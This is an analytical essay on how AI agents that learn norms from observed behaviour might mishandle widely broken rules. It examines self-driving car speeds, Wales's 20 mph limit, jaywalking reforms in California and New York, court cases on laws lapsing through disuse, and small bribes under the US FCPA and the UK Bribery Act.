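In October 2015 the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute compared self-driving cars from Google, Delphi and Audi with conventional ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* reported that the automated cars were about twice as likely to crash, even after the researchers corrected for minor crashes that drivers never report. The automated cars were not at fault in any of their crashes, many of which happened when human drivers misread what the cars were doing and hit them from behind.

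The newspaper blamed the cars' habit of following the rules closely. But the study covered only 1.2 million miles, and Brandon Schoettle, one of its authors, instead said that the cars reacted faster than people and sometimes slowed or stopped where a human wouldn't, which surprised the drivers behind. Keeping to the speed limit is separate from braking unexpectedly, and a car can do either without the other.

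Some early self-driving cars also drove well below the speed limit. A California officer stopped one in November 2015 for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Waymo's *A need for right speed* (2016) explains that Google chose low speeds for its prototypes partly because a vehicle at 35 mph carries twice the kinetic energy of one at 25. On larger roads, other drivers could usually go around them. Still, crashes involving a car that does 24 in a 35 mph zone are weak evidence of how a car would fare at the limit.

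Waymo's 2025 figure of 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have is hard to reconcile with the idea that cautious automated cars are dangerous. But like Tesla's crash totals, it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. A better test would count how often other vehicles hit automated cars from behind, sorted by how much slower than the traffic the cars were going. If driving slower than the traffic is dangerous, the rate should rise with the difference in speed, even among cars that brake smoothly.

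### Templeton's case for speeding

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, gave a reason for letting them speed that doesn't depend on Solomon's curve. In *Going the Speed Limit*, an essay published no later than October 2013, he argues that a car held to 65 mph on an American freeway will often be stuck in the right-hand lane, among merging vehicles, while traffic in the other lanes does 75. Its owner will get impatient and take the wheel, which makes the trip more dangerous if the car drives better than its owner.

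He put numbers on this, which he called arbitrary guesses. Over 360 million miles, self-driving cars would have 1 fatal crash at 65 mph and 1.2 at 75, while human drivers at 75 would have 2. If a share s of owners take over because the car is too slow, the number of fatal crashes is:

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 2 = 1 + s

So the law-abiding car does worse than the speeding one once more than 20% of owners choose to drive themselves. Even if none of them did, Templeton thought the extra speed might be worthwhile. He estimated that it would save 36 years of otherwise wasted waking time, while the additional 0.2 deaths would take about 8 years of life. He accepted that many people would give a death more weight than that.

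The result depends mostly on the figure of 1.2. Going from 65 to 75 is a 15% increase in speed, and with an exponent of 4 it would raise deaths by 77% rather than 20%. The break-even share would then rise from 20% of owners to 77%, and the years of life lost would rise from 8 to about 31, nearly as much as the time saved. That exponent describes whole streams of human traffic, and an automated car with fast reactions might do better. But Templeton offers no measurement to support his lower figure, and his conclusion holds only if the true figure is close to it.

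His argument also suits some cars better than others. The owner of a Tesla can take over at any moment, whereas a passenger in a Waymo can only accept the speed or choose another ride next time. The argument also treats the 75 mph traffic as fixed, which is reasonable while there are only a thousand or so automated cars but less so once there are millions. Templeton himself preferred the French system, in which police strictly enforce a motorway limit of 130 km/h and hardly anyone exceeds it, so a car could obey the law and still keep up with traffic.

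### Wales changes the limit

On 17 September 2023 the Welsh Government lowered the default limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 mph to 20. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km, according to *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026). An American engineer using only the 85th percentile would have raised the limit to 35 mph, because the 85th-percentile speed at the monitored sites that summer was 32.8 mph, which rounds to 35.

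Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads with few physical features to slow drivers:

| Period | Mean speed (mph) | 85th-percentile speed (mph) | Vehicles at or below 24 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (before the change) | 28.5 | 32.8 | 22.6% |
| Winter 2023/24 | 24.5 | 29.1 | 57.9% |
| Summer 2024 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 52.3% |
| Winter 2024/25 | 24.9 | 29.5 | 53.8% |
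| Summer 2025 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 51.5% |

When the limit fell by 10 mph, the mean speed fell by 3.3 mph, about a third as much. Barely half of drivers met the 24 mph benchmark in 2025, even though it already includes the usual British police tolerance. Speeds have also risen slightly since the first winter. The agency warns that these sites don't represent every 20 mph road.

Wrexham council then restored the 30 mph limit on some roads, including five monitored sites. The mean speed at those sites rose from 25.5 to 27.9 mph, still below the 29.6 mph average in summer 2023, just before the default limit changed. The data cover only two weeks at the restored limit, so nobody can say whether some of the reduction in speed will last. If drivers on the American road responded as weakly as those in Wrexham, a second survey would find an 85th-percentile speed of about 47 mph, and the limit would stay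 at 45 mph.

Crashes should be sensitive to even a 3 mph drop in speed. In Nilsson's model, total injury crashes vary with the square of mean speed, so the fall from 28.5 to 25.1 mph by summer 2024 predicts 22% fewer. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) found that collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22.5% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, using four-quarter averages. The match is this close partly by luck, because the speeds come from a few dozen sites and the collisions from the whole country. Over the same period, collisions on similar roads fell by 4.7% in England and rose by 1.5% in Scotland.

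In the latest figures, the police recorded 378 casualties on these roads from April to June 2026, down 35% from 584 in the same months of 2023. Lee Waters, the former minister who oversaw the change, told Browning that casualties had not fallen in England or on other Welsh roads. Senedd Research did find falls of 3% to 5% in England by the end of 2024, though the Welsh fall was several times larger. The Welsh Government itself says that collisions on these roads had been declining for a decade, which makes it hard to credit the whole drop to the new limit. The 2026 figures are provisional, and the final evaluation is due in 2029.

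Deaths are a weaker guide because there are so few of them. *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* (Price, 2026) describes a dispute over deaths on Welsh roads, which rose from 84 in 2024 to 91 in 2025. Those totals cover all roads, including those whose limits never changed, and chance could easily produce a difference of seven from one year to the next.

The slower drivers do not seem to have had more crashes as a result. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports that about 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. Roughly half the traffic at the monitored sites was travelling at or below 24 mph while a sixth was doing 30 or more, so the fall counts against the view that slow cars among faster ones are a hazard.

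The speed of a car that learns from demonstrations would have depended heavily on when they were recorded. A car trained on these roads in summer 2023 would still have driven at about 28 mph the morning after the limit changed. Retrained on the traffic of summer 2025, it would drive at about 25 mph. A car that followed the written rule could have slowed to 20 mph as soon as the limit changed, if it read the new signs or somebody had updated its map.

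## Jaywalking and other rules that nobody enforces

For decades, people in California and New York City jaywalked, crossing roads outside crosswalks or against the signal. Lawmakers there eventually changed the rules to match what people did, whereas Wales lowered its speed limit to change how people drove.

How often people jaywalk depends a great deal on where they are. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed pedestrians at three crossings with signals in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan, all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. They counted 5,445 crossings on working days, leaving out tourists. In Strasbourg, 41.9% of the crossings were against a red light, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya.

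Among people in Strasbourg who arrived at a red light, the share who ignored it was probably higher than 41.9%, because that figure also counts people who arrived on green. If half the pedestrians in each city arrived on red, about 84% of that half crossed without waiting in Strasbourg, compared with about 4% in Nagoya. A delivery robot that learned to cross roads from these pedestrians would ignore red lights in Strasbourg and obey them in Nagoya.

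It might also lead people to cross with it. Pedestrians in both cities were more likely to start crossing when others did, though at a red light the Japanese were only half as likely as the French to be influenced. Pelé and colleagues cite an Australian study that put the risk of a collision eight times as high when crossing on red as on green.

### How California and New York changed the law

California's legislature tried to repeal the state's jaywalking rules in 2021, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Assemblymember Ting's office (2022) explained that a second bill would leave the rules in place and limit when an officer could stop someone for breaking them. Newsom signed that bill, the Freedom to Walk Act, at the end of September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2023.

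Under California's Assembly Bill 2147, an officer may now stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision, according to a California Senate analysis. Pedestrians must still take care for their own safety. *Freedom to Walk Becomes Law in California* (2022), by the campaign group CalBike, says that the act "legalizes what people are already doing", but LAist, a Los Angeles news site, correctly pointed out that it doesn't technically decriminalise jaywalking. Ratcliffe's *Assembly Bill 2147 "Jaywalking"* (2023), a training bulletin for Sacramento police, notes that neither the act nor its legislative history defines a "reasonably careful person", so officers have to judge for themselves.

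New York City went further when its council voted on 26 September 2024 to let pedestrians cross at any point and against the signal. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 346* (2024), neither act violates the city's administrative code any longer, so police can't issue a summons for either. Mayor Eric Adams neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law in late October.

For someone who crosses an empty road against a red light, the two changes had different effects:

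| Place and period | Does a written rule forbid it? | May police ticket it? |
|---|---|---|
| California before 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| California since 2023 | Yes | No |
| New York City before February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| New York City since February 2025 | No | No |

A camera at the crossing might record much the same behaviour in every row. So an agent that copies pedestrians would need little retraining after either change, but it could not detect that the law had changed.

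An agent that learned New York's old code would make the opposite mistake. It might warn a visitor today about a fine of up to $250, or mark every mid-block crossing in a video as a violation. A developer can prevent this by storing each demonstration's date and place separately from any "lawful" or "unlawful" label, and redoing the labels when the law changes.

Even an agent that followed the news could have got the date wrong for when jaywalking became legal in New York City. Marcelo (2024), in *Crossing against the light?*, reported for the Associated Press on 29 October that it was "now legal". But the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 98 of 2024* (2024) did not take effect until 120 days after it became law, so the old ban stayed in force until February 2025.

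### Who got the tickets

Police in New York rarely enforced the ban on jaywalking. The New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* counts 867 summonses in 2024, in a city of more than 8 million people. If every resident had jaywalked just once a week, about one illegal crossing in 480,000 would have led to a summons. An agent that watched 100,000 of those crossings would probably not see anyone get a summons.

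Black people received 62% of those summonses and Hispanic people 31%. Other counts differ. Mercedes Narcisse, the council member who sponsored the repeal, told Streetsblog (2024) in September that the two groups had received 96.5% of the year's jaywalking tickets. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the news site Gothamist had counted 786 "pedestrian-related" summonses in the first half of 2024, 77% of them to Black or Hispanic people. Gothamist may have included other offences, since 786 summonses in six months seems high compared with 867 in twelve.

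Black and Hispanic residents make up about half the city, so even 77% is far out of proportion. They would have to jaywalk about 13 times as often as everyone else for even-handed policing to produce the council's figure of 93%. The council found no evidence that they do anywhere near that share of the jaywalking.

The location of enforcement may explain part of the gap. The city has identified priority zones with the most pedestrian deaths and injuries. These zones account for 52% of pedestrian deaths and 58% of jaywalking summonses, so enforcement seems roughly proportionate to the danger there. However, about 73% of the people in these zones are non-white, and non-white people received 92% of the summonses. If pedestrians there have the same racial makeup as residents, a non-white person was still about four times as likely as a white person to get a summons. Five precincts were in the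 top quarter of the city for summonses but the bottom quarter for pedestrian crashes.

Recordings of people crossing the road would show almost nothing about how police enforce jaywalking laws. They rarely include a ticket, and they can't show why an officer chose one pedestrian out of thousands. They also misrepresent people who change their behaviour to avoid the police. If a Black teenager waits at an empty crossing because he expects an officer to stop him if he crosses, his waiting looks the same as respect for the signal, and an agent inferring rules from the recordings would count it as evidence of a rule that everyone recognises.

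Adding the ticket records could make matters worse. A ticket at a stop sign is useful evidence that drivers have a duty to stop, because they seldom get one there for anything else. But a system that learned what counts as jaywalking from New York's past summonses would be quicker to flag a Black pedestrian in Harlem than a white pedestrian elsewhere who did the same thing. To distinguish the rule from the habits of the police, its designer would need a separate count of who jaywalks and where.

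### When disuse ends a law

Desuetude, the loss of a law's force through disuse, would offer another reason not to be bound by a rule that nobody follows. In the leading American example, the owner of a West Virginia oil company discovered in 1986 his manager's embezzlement, which totaled $395,515. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz Jr., tried to negotiate repayment. In August 1987 he sent the manager a letter offering a choice between a strict repayment plan and criminal prosecution.

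In *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), the West Virginia state bar's ethics committee sought a public reprimand for Printz, a lawyer, because lawyers were not supposed to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. He also appeared to have broken a 1923 statute against taking money in return for not prosecuting a crime. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia dismissed the complaint. It held that the statute was void through desuetude, or long disuse, to the extent that it stopped victims from asking for their own money back, and it set three conditions for voiding a statute on that ground.

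The statute must forbid only conduct that is wrong because the law says so (*malum prohibitum*). Conduct that is wrong in itself (*malum in se*) stays criminal however long prosecutors ignore it. The court's example was axe murder, which the state could still prosecute even if it had not done so for 50 years. The court thought that recovering stolen money was plainly harmless, but that demanding an extra $20,000 for keeping quiet would be extortion. Crossing an empty road on red also seems wrong only because a rule forbids it, whereas stepping out in front of a cyclist seems wrong in itself.

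People must also have broken the statute openly and pervasively for a long time. The court's evidence for this was rather thin, since it relied on a legal ethics handbook that treats such bargaining as normal. Jaywalking in New York would meet this condition more easily. CBS News' *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City* dates the ban to 1958 and describes jaywalking as something nearly every New Yorker does. But the court also quoted a nineteenth-century jurist, Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who thought that acts contrary to a custom interrupt it. Taken literally, that would keep almost every traffic rule in force, because some people always obey it.

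Finally, officials must have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing the statute. The last reported prosecution under the West Virginia law was in 1938. New York's ban does not meet this requirement, because police were still writing hundreds of summonses a year. The court justified desuetude partly by the unfairness of singling out one person under a law that has gone unenforced for 20 years. A New Yorker who got one of the 867 summonses for something nearly everyone does has a similar complaint, but it would fail because those summonses show that police still enforced the ban.

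California's rule comes closer to meeting the test, since the legislature itself has told police to leave safe jaywalkers alone. A court that accepted desuetude might still hesitate, because the governor vetoed a repeal a year before he signed the act.

The West Virginia judges traced the doctrine to Roman law. The Digest of Justinian says that statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them, so the people can repeal a statute by silently agreeing to ignore it. English law never adopted this idea. The Printz opinion mentions an old English offence, concealing a felony, that went unused for more than 400 years until a prosecution revived it in 1961.

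### What the US Supreme Court has made of settled practice

The strongest statement in favour of practice comes from a tax case, *Nashville, Chattanooga & St. Louis Railway v. Browning* (1940). Tennessee's constitution required uniform taxation of property. According to the railway, county assessors had valued ordinary property well below its true worth for more than 40 years, while a state commission valued railways at their full worth. The railway said this denied it equal protection of the laws.

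Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that Tennessee could lawfully have written the difference into a statute, and that the settled practice amounted to state law anyway. He wrote that long traditions of carrying out policy are often "tougher and truer law than the dead words of the written text".

In Browning, Frankfurter was writing about the practice of officials who apply the law. Jaywalkers and speeding drivers are the people the law is supposed to restrain, so his opinion is weak support for designing an agent to follow their prevailing practice. He also wrote that practice cannot override constitutional guarantees.

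He repeated the phrase 21 years later in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Poe v. Ullman* (1961). An 1879 Connecticut statute made it a crime to use contraceptives, and the state's general law on accomplices extended the offence to doctors who advised their use. Two married couples and a doctor asked the court to declare the ban unconstitutional. One of the women had been unconscious for two weeks during a pregnancy and was left partly paralysed. Another pregnancy could have killed her.

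Frankfurter, now writing for four justices, noted that drugstores sold contraceptives openly and that he could find only one attempt at prosecution, a test case the state had dropped after its supreme court upheld the law in 1940. He concluded that the state had tacitly agreed not to enforce the ban, so there was no real dispute to decide. A fifth justice, William Brennan, agreed to dismiss the case but thought the real controversy was over birth-control clinics. The West Virginia judges later cited Poe as recognising desuetude, which stretches the case somewhat, because the Supreme Court left the statute in force.

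Justice William O. Douglas disagreed with Frankfurter about the facts. The 1940 case had led every birth-control clinic in Connecticut to close, and none had dared to give advice since. A lawyer for the state told the court that minor police courts had convicted or at least tried several shopkeepers for selling contraceptives.

 

The legislature had re-enacted the ban twice since 1940 and rejected bills to repeal it. Douglas wrote that no lawyer would advise a client to rely on the supposed tacit agreement.

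Events soon proved him right. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Griswold v. Connecticut (1965)* describes how Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood league, opened a clinic in New Haven with the same doctor on 1 November 1961. A local man complained within a day, and detectives arrested them both on 10 November, less than five months after Frankfurter had dismissed the ban as one of several "harmless, empty shadows". In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban for violating the privacy of married couples.

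An agent that watched Connecticut's drugstores in 1960 would have seen contraceptives sold openly and concluded, as Frankfurter did, that the state's ban was not enforced. The agent would have had more excuse for this mistake, because it could not have seen the birth control clinics that had closed under the ban 20 years earlier. Douglas mentioned a suggestion that the ban survived because people with money or education could manage without a public clinic. If so, the agent would mostly have observed the people whom the ban affected least.

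### A restaurant in Washington

Eight years before Poe, the court had taken a much harder line on disuse. On 27 January 1950, Mary Church Terrell, an 86-year-old civil rights leader, went to lunch with three friends at Thompson's, a cafeteria in Washington, D.C. The manager told the group he didn't serve Black people. WETA's *Eat Anywhere!* (2017) explains that they had expected this and wanted a refusal they could challenge in court.

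Washington's local assembly passed two laws, in 1872 and 1873, requiring restaurants to serve any well-behaved person. An owner who refused faced a $100 fine and the loss of his licence for a year. Officials stopped enforcing the laws within a few years, and by 1950 most downtown restaurants excluded Black customers. According to Oxford University Press, the exceptions included Union Station and the federal government's cafeterias.

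Suppose a developer had trained an agent to run the till at Thompson's using recordings from those restaurants. An imitation learner would copy any refusals in the recordings. If few Black customers had ever tried to come in, it would have few examples to copy, and nobody could be sure how it would treat Terrell.

Constraint inference would do worse, because it treats avoidance as evidence of a rule. Caplan (1989), a journalist who had joined the campaign's picket lines, quotes Terrell's recollection of standing hungry outside a restaurant, reading the menu, and lacking the "grit" to go in and risk a refusal. A learner that saw her walk on would treat this like the expert's detour in the grid and conclude that a rule forbade her to enter. In fact, the only duty the law imposed was on the restaurant.

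Sanctions would mislead it too. Black customers who came in met with open disapproval, while no restaurant had lost its licence. The lack of prosecutions would be evidence against a duty only if officials would have enforced a law that was still in force. In Washington they would not have, so:

P(no prosecutions | law in force) ÷ P(no prosecutions | no law) ≈ 1

An observer could therefore infer almost nothing about whether the law existed from seventy-five years without a case. The practice had also changed over time. Terrell remembered that in the 1890s a Black person could eat anywhere in the city, so a learner trained then would have learned to serve everyone, even though the statutes were the same and equally unenforced.

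Giving the agent the written rules would not have been enough either. The code Congress adopted for the city in 1901 left out the two laws, so an agent that read it would have found no duty to serve Terrell. Campaigners learned of the laws from a 1948 report on segregation, and lawyers then had to work out whether anyone had repealed them.

A municipal judge ruled in July 1950 that the laws had lapsed. An appeal court revived the 1873 law in May 1951, but a higher court ruled 5–4 for the restaurant in January 1953. On 8 June 1953, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* that the 1873 law was still enforceable.

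Douglas wrote that opinion as well. He held that officials cannot repeal a law by failing to enforce it, because repealing laws, like enacting them, is the legislature's job. If prosecutors suddenly used a forgotten law against someone who had never heard of it, that would be a reason for leniency, but the law would remain valid. The West Virginia judges, who did not mention Thompson, treated the same unfairness as a reason to void the statute.

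Thompson does not strictly contradict Frankfurter's two opinions. Browning concerned what counted as Tennessee's tax law, and Poe concerned whether anybody faced enough of a threat to be allowed to sue. An agent might need to know both, as well as whether a statute is still valid, and it could easily confuse these questions if it had only a record of what people did.

### Telling the two dormant laws apart

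The Connecticut ban and the Washington restaurant laws both dated from the 1870s, and people openly broke both for decades. An agent that followed prevailing practice would have sold contraceptives in Connecticut and turned Terrell away in Washington. If it had found the right text, an agent that followed the written law would have served Terrell, but it would also have refused medical advice to a woman whose next pregnancy might kill her. Most people today would want the agent to serve Terrell and advise the woman, but neither policy would have led it to do both.

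Judging these laws by recent support from lawmakers would give the wrong result. Connecticut's legislature repeatedly chose to keep its ban, whereas the Washington laws came from a short-lived, partly appointed assembly, and later officials ignored them.

The West Virginia test is more promising. Restaurants had long broken the 1873 law openly, and officials had conspicuously let them, so the law could survive only if refusing to serve people because of their race is wrong in itself. It is, but a judge can't establish that from the test. The West Virginia court could assume that everyone agreed about axe murder, but a judge in segregated Washington could not have assumed the same about racial discrimination in restaurants. People disagreed about contraception too, and the man who complained about Griswold's clinic was sure it was immoral.

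A better question is who the breach harms, and whether they agreed to it. The couples in Connecticut wanted contraceptives for their own use, whereas the restaurant broke the law by refusing Terrell a meal she wanted. The Roman argument for desuetude requires everyone's silent agreement, and customers who were picketing the stores that refused them had not agreed. Washington's residents also could not elect a local legislature to settle the matter, because Congress had put the city under appointed commissioners.

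This question helps with jaywalking, though it won't settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as harm and somebody has to decide for the agent. A person who crosses an empty road on red takes most of the risk, although a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian can get hurt too. In New York, enforcement fell mainly on Black and Hispanic residents. Both facts make the old ban look more like Connecticut's statute than Washington's, and neither appears in a recording of people crossing the street.

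## Informal payments: common practice that the law forbids

An informal payment is money or a gift that a person gives an official or health worker for something the recipient should do free or for a fixed fee. A driver pays a policeman to overlook a fine, or a family pays a nurse to see their father first. Almost every country forbids its officials to take such payments. Bribing an official usually harms other people, whereas a New Yorker who crosses an empty street against the light mostly risks his own safety. When some patients pay to be seen first, those who can't pay wait longer.

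Both sides have reason to hide these payments, so nobody knows exactly how common they are. *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation* (2025) lists firms' reports of bribe requests by country, separately for firms with modern and traditional technology. Averaged over both groups, the chance of a request was about 44% in Laos in 2018 and 16% in Madagascar in 2022. In Malaysia it fell from about 47% in 2015 to almost zero in 2019.

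Some of the samples are very small. The Laotian figure comes from 20 firms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 65%. Madagascar's 2009 rate of 98% comes from 24 firms. Either the practice there changed a lot in 13 years or samples this small don't measure it very well.

Patients may have a different experience from firms. *Addressing Bribery and Associated Social Norms in Healthcare* describes a pilot project in a Tanzanian hospital that tried to reduce bribery by changing what staff saw as normal, partly through the influence of key employees.

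Suppose a freight company trains an agent on its own records. In those records, whenever goods got stuck at a certain port, an employee paid $50 and the goods were released the next day. An imitation learner will pay, and constraint inference will find no prohibition, because nobody avoided paying. The records will also contain no sanctions, as with the police interrogations that Pound described.

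### People who pay and disapprove

U4, an anti-corruption research centre, sums up the descriptive norm for bribery as "I pay bribes because everybody does". Someone can say that and still think bribery is wrong.

Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms of corruption in the field*, surveyed 311 people in Manguzi, a town in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. They described a bribe and asked how common and how acceptable such behaviour was. When participants judged what other people did or thought, they earned money if their answer matched that of another participant chosen at random, so they had a reason to report the view they thought most people shared.

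About 61% of participants believed that more than 70% of people pay bribes. Yet 66% considered bribery inappropriate or very inappropriate, and 68% believed that others did too. If more than 70% of people paid and 66% disapproved, at least 36% would have to pay despite disapproving. Participants may well have overestimated how many people pay, because people often exaggerate how common a secret practice is. But they also played a bribery game for real money, and they generally saw the payment in it as corrupt even though some of them made it.

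A payment does not show that the payer was willing. Olimov (2025), in *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication*, analysed data on 429 firms in Tajikistan and found that the same firms made both voluntary and involuntary payments, and hid resources from officials to reduce the involuntary ones. A firm might pay one official to win a favour and another because he threatens to close the shop. An agent that sees only the two payments would learn the same thing from both.

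### Posters in a South African town

The game in Manguzi shows how people can keep up a practice they dislike. A citizen wants a certificate worth 35 rand. He can pay the official fee of 15 rand or offer the official a bribe of 10. If the official accepts, the citizen gets the certificate without paying the fee, but each of the ten players in the group loses 2 rand. If the official refuses, the citizen pays the fee and another 5 rand. Leaving out the cost of other people's bribes, the citizen ends up with:

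honest application: 35 − 15 = 20

bribe accepted: 35 − 10 − 2 = 23

bribe refused: 35 − 15 − 5 = 15

If officials accept with probability p, offering a bribe earns a citizen 15 + 8p rand on average, which is more than the 20 rand from not offering one only when p is above 62.5%. So a citizen will offer a bribe if they think nearly all officials take them, but not if they think half do. An official always gains 8 rand by accepting. But when everyone bribes, citizens end up with 15 rand instead of 20, and officials are no better off than if everyone had been honest.

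Köbis and colleagues then tried to change how common people thought bribery was. They put up 20 posters around the town saying "Less and less people from KwaZulu-Natal pay bribes", which national surveys supported. While the posters were up, participants thought bribery was less common, but their views on whether it was acceptable didn't change. Fewer participants accepted bribes in the official's role, but this result was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education. Bribe offers also fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

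The effect was temporary, and some participants had shared answers. On the first day with posters, 21 of 24 participants gave the same answer about how common bribery was. Many of them worked in the same office and had learned from earlier participants which answer paid best. The researchers adjusted for that day but couldn't rule out similar coordination on others.

*The Curse of Good Intentions* gives more reason for caution. It reports a field experiment in Lagos, Nigeria, in which five anti-corruption messages mostly failed to discourage bribery in a similar game and made some people more willing to pay a bribe. The effect depended on how common people already thought corruption was. A message about the evils of corruption may remind people how widespread it is.

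AI agents could affect these beliefs too. An assistant that tells every traveller "people usually pay here" would have the opposite effect to the Manguzi posters. But suppose software that never took bribes handled 40% of applications, and citizens couldn't tell in advance whether the software or a person would handle theirs. Under the game's payoffs, offering a bribe would no longer be worthwhile, even if every human official still accepted bribes.

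### When a local norm counts

In *Ties That Bind* (1999), the American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee present a theory of when a company abroad should respect local norms. They argue that communities have "moral free space" in which to set their own rules. They call a norm authentic if most members follow it, most approve of following it, and members are free to object or leave. An authentic norm is binding only if it doesn't breach a "hypernorm", a principle so basic that it applies everywhere.

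Bribery in Manguzi fails the first part of this test, no matter how many people pay, because two-thirds of the participants disapproved of it. An agent using the theory would therefore not have to ask whether bribery breaches a hypernorm, but it would need survey data as well as records of payments.

The hypernorms matter when a community approves of a bad practice. In Washington in 1950, many white customers probably approved of restaurants that turned Black people away. If only those customers counted as the community, the exclusion would be an authentic norm, and only a principle from outside the community could rule it out. Counting Black residents as well makes approval much less likely, but the theory needs a way to decide whom to count.

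Critics mostly attack the hypernorms. Donaldson and Dunfee didn't derive them from any single moral theory or publish a complete list, so a manager who wants to condemn a practice can call any principle it breaches a hypernorm. Donaldson and Dunfee replied that people can recognise such principles without agreeing on their foundations. If at least two kinds of evidence support a principle, such as agreement among major religions and inclusion in international treaties, a manager should presume it is a hypernorm until somebody shows otherwise.

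I find this reply fairly good for serious bribery.

In December 1997 the United States and 32 other countries signed a convention against bribing foreign officials, which is the kind of evidence the theory requires. The convention is less useful for a $50 payment to a clerk, because American and British law differ on such payments.

### Two statutes that deal with custom

The general offences in Britain's *Bribery Act 2010* cover paying people to do their work improperly, and section 5 defines "improperly" by what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect. Where the work isn't subject to UK law, a court must disregard local custom, so a company can't defend itself by proving that everyone at the port pays. The exception is custom that the country's written law permits or requires, whether in a constitution, legislation or a published judicial decision.

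Section 6 creates a separate offence of bribing a foreign public official. The payer must intend to influence the official in his job and to gain business or a business advantage. The payment is lawful if the written law that applies to the official permits or requires him to be influenced by it. Section 6 sets no minimum amount, and Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026) notes that the general offences have none either.

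The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) forbids American companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. It allows a defence if the payment was lawful under the written laws of the official's country. The law firm Foley warns that local custom doesn't meet this standard, however routine the payment.

But the FCPA exempts payments meant to speed up or secure a "routine governmental action", such as issuing permits, processing visas, connecting a phone or unloading cargo. A decision to award business never counts as routine. The exemption depends on what the payment is for and has no dollar limit, although people often describe it as an exemption for small payments. Still, a company would struggle to convince a court that it paid $50,000 for a routine action such as stamping a form.

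Neither statute covers every informal payment. A patient who pays a nurse in a public hospital isn't seeking business, so the FCPA and section 6 don't apply. The British general offence could still cover a British citizen who pays a nurse abroad to jump the queue, because people expect nurses to treat patients impartially.

### Fifty dollars at customs

Suppose an American company's machine parts are sitting in a foreign port. The papers are in order and the company has paid the duty. A customs agent says release will take ten days, or one day for $50 in cash.

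Under the FCPA, the company can probably pay. Releasing goods isn't on the list of routine actions, but the list includes scheduling inspections of goods in transit and "actions of a similar nature". A British company that paid would probably commit an offence under section 6, since it would be paying an official to do his job faster and gaining a business advantage. Even if the FCPA allows the payment, the port's own country probably forbids the official to take it and may punish the company for offering it.

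The answer also depends on what the $50 buys:

| What the $50 is for | US FCPA | UK Bribery Act | Law of the port's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster release of goods that are in order | Probably exempt | Probably an offence | Probably an offence |
| Release of goods on which the company owes duty | An offence if it helps to win or keep business | An offence | Almost certainly an offence |
| A published fee for express clearance, paid to the customs office | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

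The company's records might look the same in each case, with $50 paid to customs and the goods released the next day. An agent has to find out whether a written fee exists, whether the goods are in order and who gets the money. Asking for the published tariff and a receipt would settle much of this.

The agent's advice must also depend on whom it is working for. The British Act applies to British citizens wherever they are, so a British manager at the American company could commit an offence by approving a payment that his American colleague could approve without breaking the FCPA. An agent that learned from the American's approvals would give the British manager bad advice.

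Refusing to pay may harm people outside the company. If the container held vaccines and the port had no cold storage, a ten-day delay could ruin them. The FCPA's list of routine actions includes protecting perishable goods, so an American company could probably pay. The British offence has no such exception. The Director of Public Prosecutions or the head of the Serious Fraud Office must consent to any prosecution in England and Wales and could decline, but a British company that paid would be relying on that discretion.

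### The American pause

On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the FCPA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025), one aim was to stop prosecutors using the law against Americans "for routine business practices in other nations". The guidelines ended the pause on 9 June and directed prosecutors towards serious bribery and away from what AGG's *DOJ’s New FCPA Guidelines Shifts Enforcement Priorities to Focus on National Security* quotes as "low-dollar, generally accepted business courtesies". Baker McKenzie's *America First* (2025) concluded that payments a company could describe as routine and locally accepted now seemed a lower priority.

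The statute stayed the same. Custom was still no defence in court, but it now had some influence on whether a case would reach court. An agent that inferred the law from prosecutions might have concluded in spring 2025 that Americans could legally bribe foreign officials. But a four-month pause is far too short for a law to lapse through disuse, and a later administration could still prosecute a payment made during the pause if the time limit hadn't expired.

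Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement. Prosecutions did resume. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two guilty pleas that month for conspiring to violate the FCPA, and a judge's refusal to overturn a banker's August conviction. But prosecutors had charged one of the two men by 2013 and filed a complaint against the other in 2022, so their pleas are weak evidence of how many new cases prosecutors are starting.

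In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which punishes foreign officials who demand or take bribes. Prosecutors accuse a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta of taking cash from a Tennessee company in return for appointments at the consulate. The company charged each client about $300, which covered its own services and the alleged bribe.

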